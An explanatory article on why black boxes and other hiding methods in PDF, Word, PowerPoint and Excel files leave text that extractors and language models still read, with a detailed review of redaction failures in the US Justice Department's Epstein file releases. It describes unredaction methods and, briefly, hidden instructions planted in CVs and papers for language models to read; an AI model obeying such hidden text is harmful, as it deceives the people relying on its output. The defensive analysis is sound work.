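# Hidden text and removed text in documents read by AI systems

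## What is the difference between hiding text and removing it?

Redaction means removing selected information from a document before other people receive it. Governments redact files they release to the public, lawyers redact court filings and companies redact contracts, usually to protect a secret or somebody's privacy. For a long time, people did this by hand on paper. Johnson (2019), in *Why the need to redact implies using PDF*, mentions razors, grease-paint, magic markers and photocopiers. Most documents are now shared as files, very often in the Portable Document Format (PDF), and a file can contain text that is not visible on the page.

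Suppose a one-page letter contains the line "Settlement: 40,000 euros", and the sender draws a black rectangle over that line before passing the file on. A person who opens the file sees a black bar. A program that extracts the text still returns "Settlement: 40,000 euros" along with the rest of the letter, because the rectangle covers the words without removing them from the file.

Free Law Project, an American non-profit, built a tool to find bad redactions in court documents. The most common kind is a rectangle placed over text, according to *X-Ray Bad Redaction Detector*, which presents the tool. Anyone can read the covered text by selecting it and pasting it somewhere else. The group reports in *What is X-Ray and what are "bad redactions"?* that it comes across the problem almost every day.

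### One file, two readings

A PDF stores a page as a list of drawing instructions called a content stream. VeryPDF's *Content Streams and Resources*, which reproduces part of the format's reference manual, describes these as instructions for elements "to be painted on a page". The word "painted" is fairly literal. In the model described in VeryPDF's *Adobe Imaging Model*, software places paint in selected areas, as character shapes, lines or photographs, and the marks accumulate on the page. In the letter, one instruction paints the characters of the settlement line and a later one paints a black rectangle in the same spot. The rectangle's opaque paint covers the characters, but the instruction that paints them is still in the list.

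Rendering carries out the file's instructions to produce the page image that a person sees. Text extraction uses only the instructions that place characters, and works out which letters and digits those characters stand for. A rectangle contains no characters, so a simple extractor skips the black bar and still reads the text beneath it.

Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, describe rendering and extraction as two independent processing paths. Even for a single letter, the font holds the outline that a renderer draws, while a separate table can give the character that an extractor should report. The PDF standard does not require the two paths to agree. Liu and Ming do not consider this a defect of the format, because search, copying and accessibility tools need the characters as well as their shapes, and PDF is older than the language models that now read it.

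A PDF's text layer consists of the characters that a user can select, search or copy. A page that comes straight out of a word processor (a "born-digital" page) has a text layer because the word processor wrote characters into the file. A plain scan has none, because it is a photograph of paper and its words exist only as pixels. In tests for *An Examination of the Redaction Functionality of Adobe Acrobat Pro DC 2017* (2018), the Australian Cyber Security Centre put a picture of some text into five PDFs, each made with different software, and ran a text extractor over them. The extractor found no text in any of the five files, although the words were readable on the page.

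Many scans do have a text layer, however, because someone has run optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image of a page. *A case study in PDF forensics* (Wyatt, 2025) explains that software commonly places this text invisibly over the scanned image so that people can search and copy from the page. Every word on the page is then stored both as pixels and as characters, and a redaction has to remove both. If the settlement letter had been scanned this way and someone blackened the settlement line in the image but left the OCR text, a person looking at the page could not read the line, but software reading the text layer still could.

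If OCR runs after the text is blacked out, there is only a black bar on the page and nothing to transcribe. The PDF Association's *High-Security PDF Redactions* proposes this order even for born-digital files: apply the redactions, turn the pages into images, run OCR on the images, and place the new text over them as an invisible layer.

The PDF Association, the format's trade body, offers this as a substitute for printing a document, blacking out text with a marker and scanning it back in. People took up that habit because of PDF's poor record with redaction.

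### What the words mean

In everyday speech, people use "redaction" for anything that ends in a black bar, but two different operations can produce one. Visual concealment changes how a page looks so that people cannot see the text, which stays in the file. Removal deletes every copy of the text from the file that the sender passes on. A redaction that only conceals the text has failed, even if it looks thorough.

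Johnson traces the confusion to people's experience with paper. A highlighter tool changes only the background colour, but Johnson says that people, including legal professionals who have used desktop computers for twenty years, expect a black highlight to work like a black marker on a printed sheet. A proper redaction has to leave the rest of the document intact and show that something is missing, typically with a coloured box, so it can look identical to a failed one.

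Sanitization means removing all hidden and leftover data from a file, not just the passages someone chose to redact. *Redaction of PDF Files Using Adobe Acrobat Professional X*, an older guide from the US National Security Agency, lists what Acrobat's sanitizing function deletes, including metadata, attached files, scripts, hidden layers, bookmarks, form entries, review comments and data from earlier saves.

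Where redaction stops and sanitization starts is less settled than these definitions suggest. The NSA defines redaction as removing both visible and non-visible information. Adobe, which makes Acrobat, writes in its help pages that redaction removes only visible text and graphics, and that users must sanitize hidden data separately. (The same page defines redaction as something that "permanently hides" information, an unlucky verb for an operation that deletes it.)

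Karbe (2021) describes the release of a contract between the European Union and the vaccine maker AstraZeneca. Passages had been correctly removed from the page, but the PDF's bookmarks were overlooked and disclosed the confidential information. By Adobe's definition, the file had been redacted but not sanitized, while by the NSA's, the redaction itself was incomplete. The NSA's stricter definition is more useful to anyone who needs to keep information secret. The Australian testers also adopted it, counting a redaction as successful only if the data was gone from every location in the file's structure.

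### Three tests of a redaction

A redaction has worked if people cannot see the text, software cannot extract it from the file, and no one can infer it from what remains or find it elsewhere.

The settlement in the letter is hidden from view, but an extractor can still read it. The same was true in another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's trials, where testers covered text with an image and made PDFs from the result with the same five programs. The extractor read the covered text in every file. In the five earlier files, which contained a picture of text, the words were visible but the extractor found none. If someone pastes the contents of a scanned letter into a text editor and nothing appears, the settlement may therefore still be legible on the page.

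Deleted text can sometimes be inferred even when it can no longer be seen or extracted. In a further trial, the Australian testers used Acrobat's redaction tool to delete two lines from each of five PDFs, and the lines disappeared from the stored text every time. But in the files produced by two of the programs, CutePDF and LibreOffice Writer, the font data still listed characters in the order they had first appeared in the document. The testers used that order to recover a complete password. Acrobat's sanitizing function did not clear the list either. The trial used a 2017 edition of Acrobat, so the current edition may behave differently, but it is good evidence that deleting a passage does not necessarily delete the information in it.

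The remaining letters on a page can also reveal information about the missing text. Wyatt notes that when a typeface's letters are all the same width, a reader can tell how many characters a box covers. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, worked out names from tiny shifts in letter positions, even where the text under the box had been removed.

Readers can often learn what was deleted without any special technique. If a letter's settlement line is deleted but a later paragraph mentions that half the settlement, 20,000 euros, is due in March, the reader can still work out the total. Deleting the line also fails to conceal the amount if the recipient has the original attached to an old email, which no inspection of the redacted file would reveal. Conversely, if the amount is only covered by a redaction bar, anyone can copy it from underneath, even if the letter contains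 no other hint of the amount and no other copy is in circulation.

### Marking and applying

The PDF format has had its own provision for redaction since 2006. The user first marks the passages to remove. Each mark is an annotation, a note attached to an area of the page, and the user can still move or redraw it. Johnson suggests thinking of these marks as "draft" or "candidate" redactions. *PDF redaction techniques for your documents*, from the PDF software maker Nutrient, notes that this first step "won't remove any content from the document yet". The user then applies the redactions. According to the developer documentation of Apryse, another maker of PDF software, the program then removes the content in the marked areas, puts some sign of redaction in its place and deletes the annotations.

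The delay lets a colleague check the choices before the redaction is applied and saved, after which nobody can undo it. The marks are standardized enough that the colleague can use different software. However, the intermediate file looks close to finished. In the version of Acrobat that the NSA guide covers, a marked passage has a red outline and turns black when the mouse pointer passes over it, as a preview of the final page. If the sender of the letter stops at this stage, the whole settlement line is still in the file, and the mark shows every recipient which line the sender wanted to hide.

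The NSA guide says that the changes are not final until the user saves the document, and that users should work on a copy. In Adobe's current instructions, updated in August 2026, the user selects the text, clicks Apply, chooses whether to remove hidden information, and then picks a name and location for the saved file. A careful user therefore ends up with two files and has to send the right one, because the other still contains the settlement figure.

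### When the reader is a machine

A document pipeline is the chain of steps that takes a file from upload to a language model's answer. A user uploads the letter. A parser, software that extracts text and structure from a document for other software, turns it into plain text. If there are many documents, the system may cut this text into passages and keep them in a retrieval index, a searchable store from which it later picks the passages that seem relevant to a question. The model receives those passages with the question and writes its answer. Liu and Ming point out that users do not ordinarily see the extracted text.

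Many parsers rely on text extraction, which saves time and money when there are many documents to process. *AdaParse* (Siebenschuh, Hippe and colleagues, 2025), a study of parsing scientific papers in bulk, describes extraction tools as fast and as "indiscriminately retrieving the entirety of text embedded within a document", whereas OCR is often orders of magnitude slower. *olmOCR* (2025) presents a free toolkit for converting anything from a single document to an archive of a million pages. The toolkit uses data inside born-digital files as well as a model that reads images.

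Text under a black box used to be exposed only when a person copied it, either on suspicion or by accident. Most readers of the settlement letter would never have tried. A parser that extracts text copies it automatically from every page of every upload. Someone who asks for a summary of the letter may see the 40,000 euros in the second sentence and never learn that the figure was under a bar. If the text has gone into a retrieval index, a colleague who has never opened the letter can get the same figure months later by asking what the company paid. *My team discovered something this week*, an anonymous forum post, describes a similar experience with a set of drawings. ChatGPT read a company name under black highlights, but could not read it after the drawings were properly redacted. This is one undated anecdote, but it fits what one would expect from the format.

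Some systems read only the image of each page. Thomson Reuters says its legal assistant CoCounsel runs imported PDFs through OCR, which captures only text visible to the human eye. If so, CoCounsel would see only a black bar where the settlement line had been, but would still read the sentence about 20,000 euros falling due in March.

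## How can text be hidden and still remain in the file?

The black rectangle hides the settlement line from people and from software that reads page images, but a text extractor still returns it. Some other techniques hide text even from an ordinary extractor, although a person with the right tool can recover it. Near-white text can look like blank paper to a person, but OCR software sometimes reads it.

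In *Real Redaction vs Black Boxes*, the online-tools website findutils describes a test on 22 November 2026 of eight ways to hide or remove text in a made-up two-page settlement letter. Three of the six lines on the first page were secret: a name, an account number and an amount. The name also appeared on the second page and in the file's title, because real documents repeat names in footers, references and file properties. The eight methods were three kinds of black box, a reprint of a boxed page as a new PDF, a page turned into an image, and a real redaction saved in three different ways. The test used only one small file on one computer, but its list of methods is useful because it separates methods that look alike on the page. The documentation for the PDF format and its software explains how they differ.

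### Black boxes

This is simplified PDF code for the settlement line with a box drawn over the words. Everything after a percent sign is a comment.

```
BT                              % begin text
/F1 12 Tf                       % font F1 at 12 points
1 0 0 1 72 540 Tm               % position on the page
(Settlement: 40,000 euros) Tj   % paint these characters
ET                              % end text
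0 g                             % switch to black
70 536 140 16 re                % outline a rectangle
f                               % fill it
```

The text commands follow the pattern of a small test file for PDFium, an open-source PDF library that Foxit and Google developed together. The last command, `f`, is one of the painting operators covered in the PDF Association's *8. Graphics*, a set of corrections to the PDF standard. With the words deleted, only the box is left:

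```
0 g                             % switch to black
70 536 140 16 re                % outline a rectangle
f                               % fill it
```

Both versions produce the same black bar. An extractor returns the settlement line from the first and nothing from the second.

Real files are harder to read than this. Pdftools' *The hidden layers of PDF redaction* explains that a PDF stores its content in compressed binary streams, so someone who opens the letter in a plain text editor and searches for "Settlement" may find nothing. The word may still be in the file, and a parser can find it because it decompresses the stream before looking for characters.

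A *drawn rectangle*, as in the first piece of code, is part of the page's own instructions. Shape tools produce one when they merge the box into the page on saving. The Eclectic Light Company's *PDF without Adobe* (2019) traces one failed redaction in American court papers to editing with PDFium, which had no true redaction function. The person who edited the file drew black boxes instead. Artifex's *Unmasking Fake Redactions With PyMuPDF* shows how a short script can recover the covered text using PyMuPDF, a Python library for working with PDFs. The script compares the order in which a page paints its rectangles and its characters. On a sample page, it printed the word under each of three black boxes.

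Even a function with "redaction" in its name may only draw a box. According to the manual of PDF Oxide, another programming library, applying a redaction draws a coloured rectangle over the marked area, and the data underneath "may still be present in the file". The manual suggests then saving with a full rewrite of the file, which would clear out leftovers from earlier saves but would not remove characters still in the current page's content. In MuPDF, the software on which PyMuPDF is built, applying a redaction completely removes any letter the marked area touches, according to the MuPDF.js manual. A developer who switches from one library to the other could call a similarly named function and get the opposite result.

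A *rectangle annotation* is stored in a separate list attached to the page. The page's own instructions don't change, and the viewer draws the box on top after drawing the page. findutils notes that most viewers' rectangle and comment tools make boxes of this kind. The extractor still returns the settlement line, and anyone with a PDF editor can drag the box away. Many renderers can also be set to leave out annotations. Page images made with that setting would show the settlement line, so OCR would read it too.

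Drawing the boxes before making the PDF is no safer. The PDF Association describes a company that drew black boxes in Word, used Word's converter, and ended up with thousands of incorrectly redacted documents. Printing a boxed PDF to a new PDF, the fourth method on findutils' list, may fix the box in place, but the new file can still contain the covered words as text.

*Black highlighting* added as an annotation at full opacity behaves like the rectangle annotation. Highlighting applied in a word processor changes the background behind the words, so the exported page has black letters on a black background. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Avoid Super-Embarrassing Redaction Failures*, a post on an American law blog, describes a lawyer who did this in Google Docs and saved the result as a PDF. Three keyboard shortcuts recovered everything. The blogger had seen two such documents by lawyers within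 several weeks, one of them filed under a court order that authorized the redaction.

An ordinary box is painted after the text it covers, but a word processor normally paints highlighting before the text. Artifex's script looks only for text painted before the rectangle, so it would probably miss the lawyer's highlighting, even though the page looks the same.

### Text that leaves no mark

The remaining PDF techniques hide text without a black bar, so a person may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) catalogues many of them. It focuses on instructions to language models hidden in CVs and academic papers, but the same techniques can hide a settlement figure, deliberately or by accident.

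*White text* is the most common method. The file stores the characters as usual, with an instruction to paint them white, so they are invisible on a white page. Plain text has no colour, so the extractor returns the hidden line like any other. OCR normally finds nothing, but it can be more sensitive than a person. Murray found that Tesseract, a free OCR program, could read text one shade away from pure white on a white background. He had to blur the low-contrast parts of the image to make the program behave more like a human eye.

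*Tiny text* works in much the same way. At a very small size, a sentence looks like a speck or a short straight line, but an extractor still returns all of its characters. Pictures can be hidden this way too. Electrospaces (2026), a blog about signals intelligence, reports on a slide leaked by Edward Snowden in which one screenshot contained another that was almost too small to see. Analysts restored it to its original size and identified the internal web page it showed.

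Authors can also make text fully transparent, or clip it to an area of zero size so that none of it is visible. A font can also hide text. Murray built one that drew a blank for every character, so the page looked empty but the stored text was unchanged.

*Invisible text mode* is a regular feature of PDF. A page can set a text rendering mode before it paints characters. According to the reference manual reproduced by VeryPDF, this mode determines whether a program fills the letters' outlines, strokes them, uses them as a clipping boundary, or does some combination of these. In PDFium's test file, `0 Tr` fills the letters and `1 Tr` draws their outlines. Mode 3 does neither, and GrapeCity's programming documentation, *TextRenderingMode Enum*, lists it as "Invisible". Adding `3 Tr` to the letter's code would therefore make the settlement line disappear from the page, but a user could still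 select it in a PDF viewer, and an extractor would return it.

OCR software commonly uses this mode for the searchable text it lays over a scan. Pdftools notes that the invisible words do not always line up with the printed ones, which is why the selection box in a scanned document can look slightly off-centre. Some redaction tools delete whatever lies inside a marked area. If the invisible settlement line sits a little lower than the printed one, a tight box around the printed words could miss part of it.

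*Switched-off layers* hide text from people and from some extractors. A PDF can group content into layers, which the standard calls optional content groups, and each can be on or off. When a layer is off, its content stays in the file but the viewer does not display it. Murray reports that pdftotext, a common extraction program, ignores such text, as does PyMuPDF by default, but that ChatGPT could still read it in 2025. If the settlement line were in a switched-off layer, someone could check the letter with pdftotext, find nothing, and then upload it to a chatbot that reveals the amount.

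Page images can also show layers that are turned off. An entry for August 2025 in PyMuPDF's *Change Log* records a fix for a bug that made PyMuPDF ignore the off setting when converting PDF pages to images. Before that fix, a pipeline that made page images with PyMuPDF could have shown a hidden layer.

### Text outside the visible page

Every PDF page has a MediaBox, which sets its full size, and may have a CropBox, which sets the part to show. Apple's developer documentation for *CGPDFBox.cropBox* describes the crop as a rectangle to which software clips the page's contents when displaying or printing it. Everything outside the rectangle stays in the file. If the sender of the letter moved the lower edge of the CropBox to just above the settlement line, the recipient would see a shorter page with no black bar.

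Cropping a PDF page can hide text without removing it from the file, as happened with minutes from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The news site The Intercept published the minutes in January 2018 with an article based on the Snowden documents. More than eight years later, on 11 October 2026, Libroot's *Going Through Snowden Documents, Part 9* (2026) showed that the visible extract was only a crop. Libroot, an anonymous collective that re-examines the published Snowden files, used common PDF tools to recover the whole page, including the names of intelligence staff, which it blacked out in the image it published. The article's list of documents omitted the minutes, and only a link in the text led to them, which may help explain why the discovery took so long.

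The Intercept and its partners were generally careful, but a publisher can handle most of an archive well and still use an unsafe method on a single file. According to Electrospaces, journalists mostly redacted the Snowden documents quite professionally, and the failures in one earlier batch of Libroot's findings were not very significant. But Libroot undid almost every redaction in another presentation, which Der Spiegel had published in 2014.

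The text an extractor returns from a cropped page depends on which boundary it uses. Murray notes that text outside the MediaBox stays invisible "even to tools like pdftotext", which implies that pdftotext does return text between the CropBox and the MediaBox. According to an older entry in PyMuPDF's *Change Log*, its search and extraction functions also omit characters completely outside the MediaBox by default. In Murray's experiments, however, ChatGPT could read such characters.

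The PyMuPDF manual lists a function called `clip_to_rect`, which crops a page by removing the content outside a rectangle instead of masking it.

### Earlier versions

Editing software can save changes to a PDF as an *incremental update*, which adds them to the end of the file and leaves the existing contents as they are.

A PDF consists of numbered objects, and the instructions for a page are one such object. Software finds objects through a cross-reference table, which gives each object's position in the file, as the PDF Association explains in its corrections to the standard. Suppose object 12 in the letter contains the settlement line, and the sender deletes the line and saves incrementally. The software adds a new object 12 without the line to the end of the file, together with a new cross-reference section that points to it. The old object 12, which still contains the line, remains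 earlier in the file.

A viewer follows the newest pointers and shows the page without the line. An ordinary extractor does the same, so a language model given its text will usually miss the figure too. But a person who cuts off the additions at the end of the file gets the previous version back. The Eclectic Light Company describes recovering complete earlier versions of some PDFs this way, along with "orphaned" content that no current page displays.

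A correct deletion can therefore fail because of how someone saves the file, which is presumably why findutils saved its real redaction in three different ways. The example in the MuPDF.js manual could have this problem because it applies a redaction and then saves the result with the option "incremental". The library may have a safeguard against this combination, but a developer who copies the example should check what the output file contains. Acrobat avoids the problem by building a new document from scratch when it applies redactions.

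Removed text can survive even when the software rewrites the whole file. If it copies every object into the new file, including those that no page uses any more, the old settlement line is copied too. PDF libraries usually offer an option, often called "garbage collection", that drops unused objects on saving. The software that first created a file can also affect what remains, as the leftover font data in the Australian tests showed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore recommended checking a PDF's metadata before redaction to confirm that Acrobat, Acrobat Distiller or Word had produced it.

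### Word, PowerPoint and Excel

A PDF can also carry whole files as attachments. Pdftools gives the example of someone who obscures a spreadsheet excerpt on a PDF page but leaves the original Excel file attached.

Office files have more places where text can be hidden than PDFs do, because they are meant for people still working on them. A modern Word, PowerPoint or Excel file is a compressed folder of smaller files, most in a text format called XML. The screen shows only part of what the folder contains.

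In Word, a sentence deleted while change tracking is on stays in the file, marked as deleted. The author can switch to a view without markup, where the sentence disappears, and send the file believing it is gone. Accepting the change removes it. Comments are stored in a separate part of the file, so a remark such as "can we go above 40,000?" can remain after the line it refers to is deleted. Word also has a font setting that hides text on the page but keeps it in the file. Some parsers extract all of this text, while others are designed to reproduce the final version and leave out deletions or comments.

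The visible document can also differ from the stored one for reasons its author could not have guessed. An article published by Columbia University (2018) describes a sensitive Word document that circulated within an internal project at AT&T many years earlier. The article's writer, who did not use Windows, opened the file in an open-source program and saw something different from what his colleagues saw. The person who created the file had had two documents open in Word. This is a reason to test a file in a second program, but it is not evidence about Word today, because current versions use a different file format.

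PowerPoint stores speaker notes with each slide, but the audience doesn't see them. A presenter who removes a settlement from a slide may leave it in the notes, where a parser that reads notes will find it. Hidden slides and text boxes dragged off the edge of a slide also stay in the file, where a parser can find them.

Excel can hide rows, columns and entire sheets. The cells keep their contents, and the file records that Excel should not display them. A sheet set to "very hidden" is also left out of the usual menu for unhiding sheets. Software that reads a workbook sheet by sheet will usually return hidden cells too, unless its developer has added a check for them.

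A spreadsheet can contain hidden data that its sender doesn't notice. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom of information request about staff numbers with an Excel file. A hidden sheet in the file listed the surname, initials, rank or grade, department and place of work of all 9,483 officers and staff. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that employees had prepared the answer in the file they had exported from the personnel system and had overlooked the original sheet.

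The other breach began in February 2022, when someone working for the Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The sender thought it contained about 150 names, but it had information on 18,714 applicants. Officials described the rest as hidden data, which can mean a hidden sheet, hidden rows or records filtered out of view. In the police case, the hidden data was one complete sheet. Neither sender had tried to redact anything. Both believed they were sending a small amount of information because that was all they could see.

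Excel's pivot tables are a less obvious place for deleted data to remain. They condense a long list into totals, and to do this quickly they normally keep a copy of the list, called a cache. If a company summarizes its settlements by year and then deletes the sheet with the individual amounts, the cache can still hold every amount. Double-clicking a total may bring up the records behind it. A parser that reads only cells returns the totals, while one that opens every part of the file can also return the cached list.

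### Pictures of text

Cropping a picture in Word or PowerPoint usually leaves the full image in the file so the user can adjust the crop later. If someone pastes in a photograph of the letter and crops away the settlement line, a recipient can drag the edge back and reveal it. Office programs have a command that permanently deletes the cropped areas.

On phones, people often black out words with a marker tool, and some of these markers are slightly translucent. Several overlapping strokes look solid, but the covered pixels may still be a little darker where there are letters, and raising the brightness and contrast can make the letters visible. An opaque black shape saved as part of the image leaves no such difference.

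Blurring and pixelation reduce the detail in a picture without removing all of it. Pixelation replaces each small square with its average colour. Someone who knows the typeface of a hidden amount can pixelate possible amounts in the same way and look for one that produces the same squares. Redactable, which sells redaction software and has an interest in making rival methods look weak, names a tool called Unredacter that reconstructs pixelated text. The reasoning still holds, because different amounts produce different patterns of squares, whereas a solid black bar looks the same over any amount.

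### Techniques compared

For Office files, the last column assumes that someone has first turned the document into page images.

| Technique | What a person sees | What text extraction returns | What OCR of the page image returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn rectangle | A black bar | The covered text | Nothing under the bar |
| Rectangle or black highlight annotation | A black bar that an editor can move or delete | The covered text | Nothing, or the text if the renderer leaves annotations out |
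| Black highlighting in a word processor | A black bar | The text | Nothing under the bar |
| White text | Blank space | The text | Usually nothing, but sometimes text that is slightly off-white |
| Tiny text | Nothing, or a speck or thin line | The text | Usually nothing |
| Invisible text mode | Nothing, or only the scan that the text accompanies | The text | Only what is legible in the scan |
| Switched-off layer | Nothing | Depends on the extractor | Nothing, unless the renderer ignores the layer setting |
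| Text outside the CropBox | A smaller page | Depends on the extractor | Nothing, unless the renderer uses the full page |
| Earlier version of a PDF | The latest version | The latest version, though recovery tools can return older ones | The latest version |
| Tracked deletion in Word | Depends on the chosen view | Depends on the parser | Depends on the view used for the page image |
| Speaker notes in PowerPoint | The slide alone during a presentation | The notes, if the parser reads them | The slide alone, unless the export includes notes |
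| Hidden rows or sheets in Excel | The visible cells | Usually all cells | The visible cells |
| Pivot table cache in Excel | Totals | Totals, and the list if the parser opens the cache | Totals |
| Pixelated picture of text | Coloured squares | Nothing | Usually nothing legible, though matching candidates can identify the text |
| Text deleted and replaced by a box | A black bar | Nothing | Nothing |

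## What went wrong, and what did not, in the Epstein files?

In December 2025, the US Justice Department began publishing its records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019. Within days, visitors to the department's website were copying text from under black boxes. The text came from older court papers, though news reports blamed the department's new redactions. The new files that the PDF Association inspected did not have this fault, but later batches exposed victims in other ways.

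### The law and the first release

Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act almost unanimously, and President Trump signed it on 19 November 2025. The act required the attorney general to publish nearly all of the Justice Department's unclassified Epstein records in a searchable and downloadable database, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) in a later lawsuit. The Dispute Index's history of that lawsuit, *Phang v. Blanche* (2026), says the department had 30 days, until 19 December. The department could withhold information that identified victims, for example, but could not redact anything just to spare someone embarrassment.

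The database had to be searchable, so if the department turned redacted pages into images, it would have to add a text layer afterwards.

On the day of the deadline, the US Department of Justice (2025) told Congress that it was producing hundreds of thousands of pages. Bloomberg Government's *Epstein File Trove Includes Celebrity Photos, Redacted Files* (2025) reported that more would follow in the coming weeks because the department said it could not process everything in time. That day's seven numbered batches, which the department calls "data sets", contained 4,085 PDFs with a total of 9,659 pages. The department's online Epstein Library also held papers from earlier court cases.

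The copy-and-paste reports began with one of these older papers, a complaint by the US Virgin Islands seeking damages from Epstein's estate. In *DOJ appears to bungle Epstein Files redactions*, published by the technology site The Verge on 23 December, Feiner (2025) reported that some of its redactions seemed to disclose what they were meant to hide.

### What the PDF Association examined

Wyatt had published his examination for the PDF Association the day before. He ran automated checks on all 4,085 PDFs but looked closely at only a small random sample, so some of his findings are much better supported than others.

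The automated checks found no annotations in any file, which rules out boxes and highlights that a reader could drag away. The files also had no bookmarks, attached files, form fields or scripts, which are some of the usual places to find leftover text.

Wyatt relied on the sample to check the boxes. In every box he investigated, the department had changed the pixels of the page image, and there were no characters underneath. An extractor returned only OCR text, some of it badly garbled. The first file in the release is a photograph of a handwritten sign, partly blacked out, and most of its text layer is wrong. A language model given only this layer would misread the sign, but it would not receive the text under the box.

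The department also seems to have done the redaction and OCR in the right order. In that first file, the original page image is followed by an incremental update that contains fonts and metadata from OmniPage, an OCR program. This suggests that OCR ran on a page that already had its redaction box.

Photographs had gone through a similar process. Digital cameras normally save pictures as JPEG files, which can record the camera's serial number and location. Wyatt found no JPEGs in the release. The department had converted the photographs to coarse bitmaps with at most 256 colours, which removed this information but also made writing in the pictures harder to read.

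Some documents looked like scans but had probably never been on paper. Their pages had no dirt, staple marks or uneven edges, and they were all tilted by exactly the same amount. Wyatt thinks someone turned digital documents into images, then tilted the images with software.

The cleaning missed some hidden data. In the files Wyatt sampled, a record of the software used and the time of processing remained, although no ordinary PDF program would display it. One comment line, which Wyatt did not trace, appeared in more than 3,600 files. One placeholder page reading "No Images Produced" kept its title, author and other properties, along with a programmer's comment. None of this exposed a victim, but it shows that the process could miss data outside the visible page, and in another file that data might have been sensitive.

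The sampled files also contained earlier versions of themselves. The department had stamped every page with a Bates number, a unique identifier lawyers use to track pages, and had saved the numbers as an incremental update. Removing that update would restore the page without its number, but the black box would remain because it was part of the underlying image.

Wyatt misread the numbers in the file names, which count pages rather than files. Each file takes the number of its first page, so most of the apparent gaps are the later pages of longer documents. Because the names run from 1 to 9,664 but there are only 4,085 files, he concluded that at least 5,879 PDFs were still unreleased. The release has 9,659 pages, which fill the range almost completely. The eighth data set, which came out a few days later, fits the same pattern, with 29,343 pages and file names that span 29,348 numbers.

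### The older court papers

By 26 December, reports of recoverable redactions had spread so widely that Wyatt added an update. He stood by his finding that the department had correctly redacted data sets 1 to 7. The reports he checked were about other files on the department's website.

Bates numbers distinguish the two groups. Every page released under the act has a number beginning with "EFTA", the act's initials, and the files with recoverable text had no such numbers. Wyatt identified two of those files as exhibits from court cases, with black boxes drawn over live text. He also looked up the page that illustrated a Guardian article about the problem, which had an EFTA number and sound redactions.

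The Virgin Islands government filed the complaint in its own name, so its lawyers may have drawn the boxes before the Justice Department had the file. The exhibits therefore may not prove, as Wyatt thought they did, that the department's earlier redaction methods were inadequate. The department was still responsible for posting the file without checking what lay under the boxes.

His defence of the newer files is also limited, because it rests on a small sample from the first seven data sets. He took only a cursory look at the eighth, which has 10,593 PDFs and some Excel spreadsheets, and he wrote before the much larger release of January 2026.

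*Defective Redactions in DOJ Court Filing Archive* (2026), a report by an anonymous group dated 23 April, describes what later happened to the court papers. The group reports that the original web addresses stopped working on 20 February, and that by 25 February the department had replaced the PDFs with page images and an invisible OCR layer. One exhibit, whose name and case number match one of the two that Wyatt had identified, grew from 795 KB to 7.8 MB. The group could not extract any redacted text from the new versions.

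If those dates are right, the faulty files stayed online for about two months after the press described the fault. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had been saving copies since 19 December, so the old file is still available, although the replacement protects people who download the exhibit today.

The group's headline figure of about 12,000 affected documents needs more caution, because it is roughly the number of PDFs in the entire court archive. The catalogue of recovered passages covers 56 documents from seven cases, and three of those cases had no entries left after the group removed false alarms. The report lists the remaining 11,000 or more files as future work. There may well be more than 56 faulty documents, but the group has not shown that there are thousands.

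The 56 documents do not all seem to have the same fault. The report names one root cause, rectangles drawn over text, but on many of the pages it flagged, the black bar was part of a scanned image. If the recovered words came from under those bars, they were probably in an OCR layer made before the redaction and never deleted. The two faults need different fixes, and a tool that checks for one may miss the other.

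### Names, copies and recordings

On 30 January 2026, the department released more than three million additional pages, over 2,000 videos and 180,000 images. DW's *Epstein files* (2026) reports that three days later, the department told a federal court it had published information identifying victims, partly because of "human or technical error". It had already taken down thousands of files, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ takes down thousands of Epstein docs*.

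DW, the German international broadcaster, spent months comparing copies of the archive and found dozens of files with identifying details. In one transcript, the department had redacted a survivor's name on every page except the last, where a lawyer thanked her by name. Readers needed no special software to see the name, which was still online when DW published its report at the end of July.

The US Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (4 January 2026) helps to explain such mistakes. It gave reviewers a list of victims' names, which the review software highlighted on the page. The protocol warned that the highlighting could miss misspelled names and did not work on images or Excel files, so reviewers had to find those names by eye.

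The reviewers also worked from a changing list of names to protect. The US Department of Justice's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter to Congress of 30 January, explains that victims' lawyers supplied more names during the review and that the department decided some other names no longer needed protection. More than 500 people did the first round of review, and a second group of 40 lawyers then checked a sample of their work. The letter called variations "inevitable", because the collection contained many full and partial duplicates and different reviewers could make different choices about each copy.

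A reader who compares two such copies can fill in the gaps in one from the other.

Burning a box into an image deletes only the pixels it covers. If the box is too short for a name, the last letters remain visible, and OCR can add them to the new text layer.

DW also found inconsistently redacted copies in audio. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology analysed more than 150 recordings for the broadcaster. In one, a call to a tip line, an editor had bleeped out the caller's phone number but left a name audible. The same data set contained another version of the call with the caller's full name and contact details. The researchers also noticed that the style of redaction varied between recordings.

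The redaction instructions may sometimes have been at fault. A February blog post, *Recreating uncensored Epstein PDFs from raw encoded attachments* (2026), complains that the release included login details that let strangers into Epstein's account. The protocol told reviewers to redact Epstein's social security number and phone numbers and nothing else, so a reviewer who followed it literally would have left a password unredacted.

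It is not clear how many files the department withdrew. DW found that more than 500,000 had disappeared between the first days of the release and its download in mid-February. A community project puts the number at about 64,000 in *DOJ Document Removal Audit* (2026), after twice correcting an original count of 78,234, partly because its scanner had counted the website's age check as removals. The two projects used different methods, and their numbers are too far apart for either to be a safe estimate. DW also found files that had kept the same names but changed in content, some with added redactions and others with added information.

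Taking files down did not remove the copies others had already made. Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional* describes a lawsuit over the exposure of more than 100 survivors. The suit alleges that Google and the AI company xAI continue to republish their details.

### Attachments printed as code

The most unusual failure involved email attachments. Email was built to carry plain text, so mail software converts an attached file into a long string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The usual method, base64, turns the word "Settlement" into `U2V0dGxlbWVudA==`. The recipient's software converts the string back into the original file. Some of the released emails showed these strings in full, over many pages.

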